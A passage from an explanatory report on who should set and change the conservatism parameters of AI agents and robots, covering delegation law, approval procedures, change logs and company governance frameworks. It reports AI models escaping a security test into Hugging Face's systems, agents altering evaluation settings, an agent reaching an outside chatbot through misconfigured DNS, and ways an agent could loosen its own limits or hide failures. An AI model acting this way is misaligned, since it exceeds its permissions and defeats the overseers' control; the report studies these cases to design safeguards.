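Answers also differ between countries. In the British and Japanese survey, most Japanese respondents wanted driverless cars to give priority to pedestrians, while British respondents were divided. A company that consulted a panel in one country and used the resulting setting everywhere would impose it on people who might have chosen otherwise.

Public input can change how an AI system behaves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own, and was about as capable. But the participants chose principles in words, such as what the chatbot should value, and nobody asked them how many wrong refusals they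 would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

The British workshops on driverless cars and the trials with the four-legged robot suggest that asking that kind of question is possible. Participants can't supply the failure rate, so somebody must measure it and tell them before they choose.

### Letting an AI system propose the threshold

AI systems that use the calibration update rule already adjust λ without anyone's approval, although a person chooses the target rate. A more capable system could also simulate thousands of settings, estimate the injuries and delays each would cause, and recommend one.

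US administrative law can help answer this question because it has long dealt with who may exercise power on someone else's behalf. Congress may let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that agencies could use machine learning within this doctrine, partly because officials must specify a learning algorithm's objective precisely and in advance. This can make the guidance clearer than the wording of many statutes.

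Courts also ask who makes the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private non-profit estimates the figures that the Federal Communications Commission uses to set a charge on telephone companies. The Court held that Congress had given enough guidance and that the commission had kept the power to decide. The same division of work could apply to setting λ, although the case did not involve AI. A legislature or regulator would state the goal, such as a maximum injury rate that no district may exceed. The AI system would propose a value of λ with its evidence. A named official would then accept, change or reject the proposal, give reasons, and answer for the result.

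This gives the AI system a task it may do better than any person, and leaves the value judgement with people who can lose their jobs over it. It works only if those people make that judgement in the guidance. An instruction to "balance safety and efficiency" would leave the AI system to decide how many injuries a faster delivery is worth, and the official might never notice.

The official could also develop approval fatigue, as the testers did in Anthropic's study. If a well-argued proposal arrives every week and is nearly always sound, the official could easily begin to sign without reading. Sending fewer proposals would help. Showing the official the rejected settings, with the injuries and delays expected from each, would also help by giving the official a choice between alternatives.

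More care is needed when an AI agent proposes limits on its own behaviour. If its training rewarded finished tasks, it may favour settings that let it ask for approval less often. Whoever approves the agent's permissions could therefore get evidence from a separate system or from tests the agent didn't design. Anthropic similarly withholds an agent's explanations from the classifier that checks the agent.

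### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how far such delegation should go. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make decisions on which lives depend. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

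Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

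The companies compete with one another, and a promise to keep humans in charge commits them to little until somebody specifies which decisions it covers. Amodei's distinction is useful here, but his example of driving involves both sides of it. Driving a car is a task, while deciding how much danger pedestrians must accept is part of governing a city. Yet every following distance a car keeps and every gap it accepts in traffic reflects some decision about that danger. If nobody has set a limit, the car's training will determine it.

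## Dividing the authority and controlling changes

Each of these candidates can make part of the decision about a conservatism parameter, but none is well placed to make it alone. A workable procedure has four steps, and the decisions at each step must stay within the limits set by the earlier ones.

1. A law or regulator sets an outer limit.
2. The developer tests a range of settings inside that limit and picks a default.
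3. The deployer chooses a setting within the tested range for its own site.
4. The user may tighten the setting, and may loosen it only where the user alone bears the added risk.

An outer limit protects bystanders, who have no contract with the company and can't change the system's settings. It works best as a limit on outcomes, such as the speed at which a machine may touch a person, because a legislature can't specify a decay rate for every robot. But such limits take years to write, and some systems have none. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the British institute's expertise to developers but says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems each of them controls. Without an outer limit, the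 developer's range becomes the limit, and nobody in the procedure represents the bystanders.

The developer has the test results, and its default matters because many people never change it. The developer also profits from a wide range of settings and a less conservative default, so it should publish the results measured at both ends of the range, along with the test conditions.

The deployer knows its own site, but other people bear much of the risk. It may therefore choose only settings that the developer has tested, and it should consult the people exposed to that risk before loosening a setting.

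Users are often the first to notice danger, and they shouldn't need permission to be more careful. Letting them loosen a setting respects their freedom to take risks with their own property, but they may be wrong about whose property is at risk.

### A warehouse robot's decay rate

In this example with invented figures, a robot carries pallets at up to 2 m/s. Its barrier function h is the distance to the nearest person, so the filter limits the robot's speed to k times that distance.

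Suppose a regulator rules that a robot may not touch a standing person at more than 0.3 m/s. The developer finds that the robot's sensors can overstate a distance by 0.4 metres. A robot travelling at the filter's limit would make contact at 0.4 × k m/s, so k may not exceed 0.75. Braking lowers that maximum to 0.6, because following the filter at top speed takes a deceleration of 2 × k m/s² and the robot can manage only 1.2 m/s² with a full pallet. The developer tests values from 0.2 to 0.6 and ships the robot with k = 0.4, at which it starts to slow down five metres from a person.

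The company that runs the warehouse wants k = 0.5 in its main hall, where the robot would start to slow down at four metres. This value of k is inside the tested range. In the cold store, however, a slippery floor halves the braking, so k may not exceed 0.3 and the approval for the main hall doesn't apply. A worker restocking a low shelf can reduce k in that aisle or stop the robot, but can't raise k.

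The range also needs a lower limit. At k = 0.1, a robot two metres from a person would move at only 0.2 m/s and block the aisle for everyone behind it.

### A coding agent's permission mode

Suppose a software company's programmers use an agent with three modes: one requires a person's approval for every change, one lets a classifier decide, and one requires no approval. None of the laws described below prescribes a permission mode, but contracts and data-protection law limit what may be done with customers' data, so the company has to work out which modes comply.

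The company allows the classifier mode for ordinary code and requires a person's approval whenever the agent can reach a live database. It allows the mode that never asks for approval only inside a disposable virtual machine with no passwords and no network connection. Any programmer can switch to a stricter mode. Claude Code's managed settings, described earlier, can enforce some rules like these.

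Who bears the risk depends on what the agent can access, regardless of who owns the computer. If a programmer's personal laptop stores a password for a shared server, an agent running on it can damage other people's work, so owning the laptop doesn't by itself entitle the programmer to choose the conservatism parameter freely.

### Rules for each change

| | Robot's decay rate k | Agent's permission mode |
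|---|---|---|
| Who may loosen it | The site's safety manager, within the tested range, after consulting floor staff | The person responsible for the systems in reach; the programmer only if nobody else's work is in reach |
| Who may tighten it | Any worker on the floor, at once | Any programmer, at once |
| Evidence needed to loosen it | Braking tests on that floor with a full load, then a month's trial in one hall | Test tasks like the team's own, using the current model and classifier |
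| What the log records | Old and new k, area, software version, reason, test results, approver, expiry date | Old and new mode, model and classifier versions, systems in reach, reason, approver, expiry date |
| What restores the stricter value | Contact with a person, too many near misses, or new brakes, sensors or controller | An unrequested change to a shared system, a new model or classifier, or the end of the task |

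Whoever approves a change should decide in advance what result will reverse it, because a manager whose output has just risen will be tempted to explain away a bad month. Suppose the main hall usually logs 40 near misses a month, and the safety manager decides that 55 or more in any month of the trial will restore k = 0.4. If near misses occur independently and the true rate hasn't changed, chance alone would trigger a reversal in about one month in 70. If the true rate has doubled, a reversal is almost certain. If it has risen by a quarter, the chance of a reversal is only about one in four each month, so one month below 55 doesn't show that the looser setting is as safe as the old one.

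Even if the agent completes 300 test tasks without an unrequested deletion, its true rate of such deletions could be as high as 1%. A team that runs 2,000 tasks a month could then have 20 of them a month. That may be tolerable for code that programmers can restore, but not for a customer database. The company would do better to withhold the database password from the agent than to keep testing.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose a similar log in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. The log records an agent's permissions, configuration and policies when the agent starts, then its actions and every human approval or override. They illustrate the scheme with an office email agent but don't test whether it prevents harm.

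A log is of little use if only the people who made the changes read it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, the chief executives of some AI companies have committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. GovAI recommends that these evaluators examine, among other things, the permissions of agents used inside the company, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The evaluators could then check whether the settings in use match the approved ones.

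### Why loosening needs more evidence

The gains from a looser setting show up in the same week's output, but the harm may take years to appear. The person asking for the change is also usually the one who benefits. Both facts make it too easy to loosen a setting and hard to notice when that was a mistake.

The break-even rule for refusals also applies to delaying a change for review. Suppose each week of review costs £1,000 in lost output if the looser setting is safe, and each week of use causes £30,000 of harm if it isn't. A week's review that would reveal the problem is worthwhile whenever the chance that the setting is unsafe exceeds 1,000 / 31,000, or about 3%. Delaying a needed tightening costs £30,000 a week, while a needless one costs £1,000 a week, so it makes sense to tighten first and review afterwards.

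OpenAI worked in this order after its models escaped from a security test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused research workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

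Cheng and colleagues apply the same principle to agents over a longer period. An agent starts by making recommendations to a person who decides, then shares the planning and execution, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally works more independently within limits that people can audit. It should advance only after showing that it is reliable. They don't say how many successful tasks would show this, so someone still has to choose the number.

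### When the stricter setting is the dangerous one

Loosening a setting shouldn't have to wait for a slow review if the stricter setting itself causes harm. If a robot freezes across a fire exit, workers can't wait a week for a safety manager's review. Any worker should be able to release its brakes and push it aside, even though this loosens a protection. The release can apply only to that robot, last a few minutes and be logged automatically. Similarly, Waymo's confirmation checks added to the congestion during San Francisco's power cut, and a slow review of a looser setting would have prolonged that congestion.

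People may also switch off a strict setting. Suppose a strict mode stops 90% of an agent's harmful actions when it is on, but users bypass it in a quarter of their sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the strict mode stops 67.5% of them overall. A milder mode that stops 80% but is bypassed in only 5% of sessions stops 76%. A company considering a stricter mode should therefore measure how often people bypass the current one, and treat a rise in bypassing as a reason to reconsider.

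The stricter setting isn't always obvious. Anthropic's classifier blocked more of the planted commands than the human testers did, and a larger k can leave more room when a person walks towards a robot. Developers should test which direction of change is safer in the conditions that matter, and require stronger evidence for changes that increase measured harm.

Even sensible tightening can accumulate. If a site tightens a setting after each of four incidents and loses 10% of its output each time, it ends up with about two-thirds of its original output, although nobody decided that losing a third was worthwhile. Expiry dates prevent this drift. For example, a worker's tightening could last three days, after which the safety manager must either give a reason for renewing it or let it lapse. If a lapse would be dangerous, the stricter value should stay until the manager decides.

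### Keeping the setting out of the system's reach

If an agent can change a limit, that limit restrains it only until the agent changes it. An agent trained to finish tasks may find that a looser permission mode is the quickest way to finish one, even if it intends no harm. A web page that the agent reads could also contain a hidden instruction from an attacker to change the mode. OpenAI reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

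The developer should give the agent's account read-only access to the setting and require a person's separate login to change it. The agent must also be unable to start a second agent with wider permissions. Someone should then log in with the agent's permissions and try to change the setting, because a boundary can fail at a component that nobody associated with it. For example, in September 2026, an OpenAI agent on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, which OpenAI had misconfigured.

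Systems that calibrate themselves change λ after every action. This is compatible with this rule if a person fixes the target rate, the step size and the permitted range, and the system can't alter any of them or the record of failures. With the step size of 0.1 and the 5% target used earlier, hiding one failure leaves λ 0.1 lower than recording it would. That is the same reduction as 20 safe steps would produce, and it happens without anyone changing the setting directly.

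A system should still be allowed to act more cautiously than its setting requires. For example, a robot may stop, or an agent may ask before acting. The stored value stays the same, and people can see how often the system departs from it.

### Which changes the law covers

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original compliance assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

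Changing a single parameter can meet this definition. Suppose the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants has assessed cut-off scores from 0.4 to 0.7. An employer that moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 remains a deployer. If the employer chooses 0.9 and the tool no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirements, the employer could become the provider and have to assess the whole system. The range the developer tested therefore has legal weight if the developer included it in the original assessment. Under the Act, most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so companies need to check which date applies to their systems.

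A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so changing its permission mode wouldn't trigger Article 25 unless the company also gave the agent a high-risk job, such as screening applicants. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model inside the agent. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that a company which modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Changing a threshold or mode takes far less computing power than that.

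The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is more relevant to the warehouse robot. It requires machinery to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which could include a new decay rate. This is a much weaker requirement than having someone approve the change.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, however, the law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes and the tests each must pass, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

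Such a plan can cover a single parameter. For example, it might let the maker of a sepsis alarm move the alarm's threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 as long as the alarm still detects 90% of cases in a specified test. The manufacturer and regulator agree on the evidence required before either sees the results. This is the closest existing model for the tested range in the procedure above. But the plan covers the manufacturer's changes and gives a hospital no general right to make its own. The test may also become unsuitable if the patients change after the FDA authorises the plan.

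US carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally don't need NHTSA's approval before they change a driving parameter, so a recall restores the stricter value only after somebody has recognised the danger. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge, and a software update can count as the repair. A recall can target one behaviour, as Tesla's recall over rolling stops and Waymo's over school buses did.

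### OpenAI's reviews and halt orders

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review (described in detail by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations.

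These reviews apply to moves between stages, so loosening one classifier's threshold within a stage would not by itself trigger them. A separate OpenAI rule covers some smaller changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company must revise its published safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. That rule might cover connecting an agent to a payment system but not changing its permission mode.

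A halt order can stop a single job, whatever went wrong with it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, it defaults to the stricter state and stops the output. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers can't disable it by leaving a stop function out of their own programs. It covers OpenAI's research but not customers' agents.

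The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that in the September case monitoring software flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours. Stan also reports that US lawmakers are pushing for AI kill switches. A law that specified only the speed of the switch would not cover the time people take to decide. A company can shorten that time by giving the person on duty the authority to stop a job without consulting anyone.

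### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 and opened it to comments for six weeks. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes red lines that neither the organisation operating a model nor its users can override, such as a ban on helping with cyberattacks. Under the draft, models must not expand the goals they have been given or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Any agents a model delegates work to must observe limits at least as strict and obey the same shutdown instructions.

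These rules would forbid a model from loosening any of its own settings if that took it beyond its instructions. They deal much less with changes made by people. A Microsoft engineer could lower a penalty weight, or a customer could choose a bolder permission mode, without breaking the code as long as the model stayed within the red lines. Microsoft plans to use a revised version of the code to guide model development from 2027. Even then, a model trained to leave its settings alone might sometimes change them, so the setting would still need an access control that the model can't bypass.
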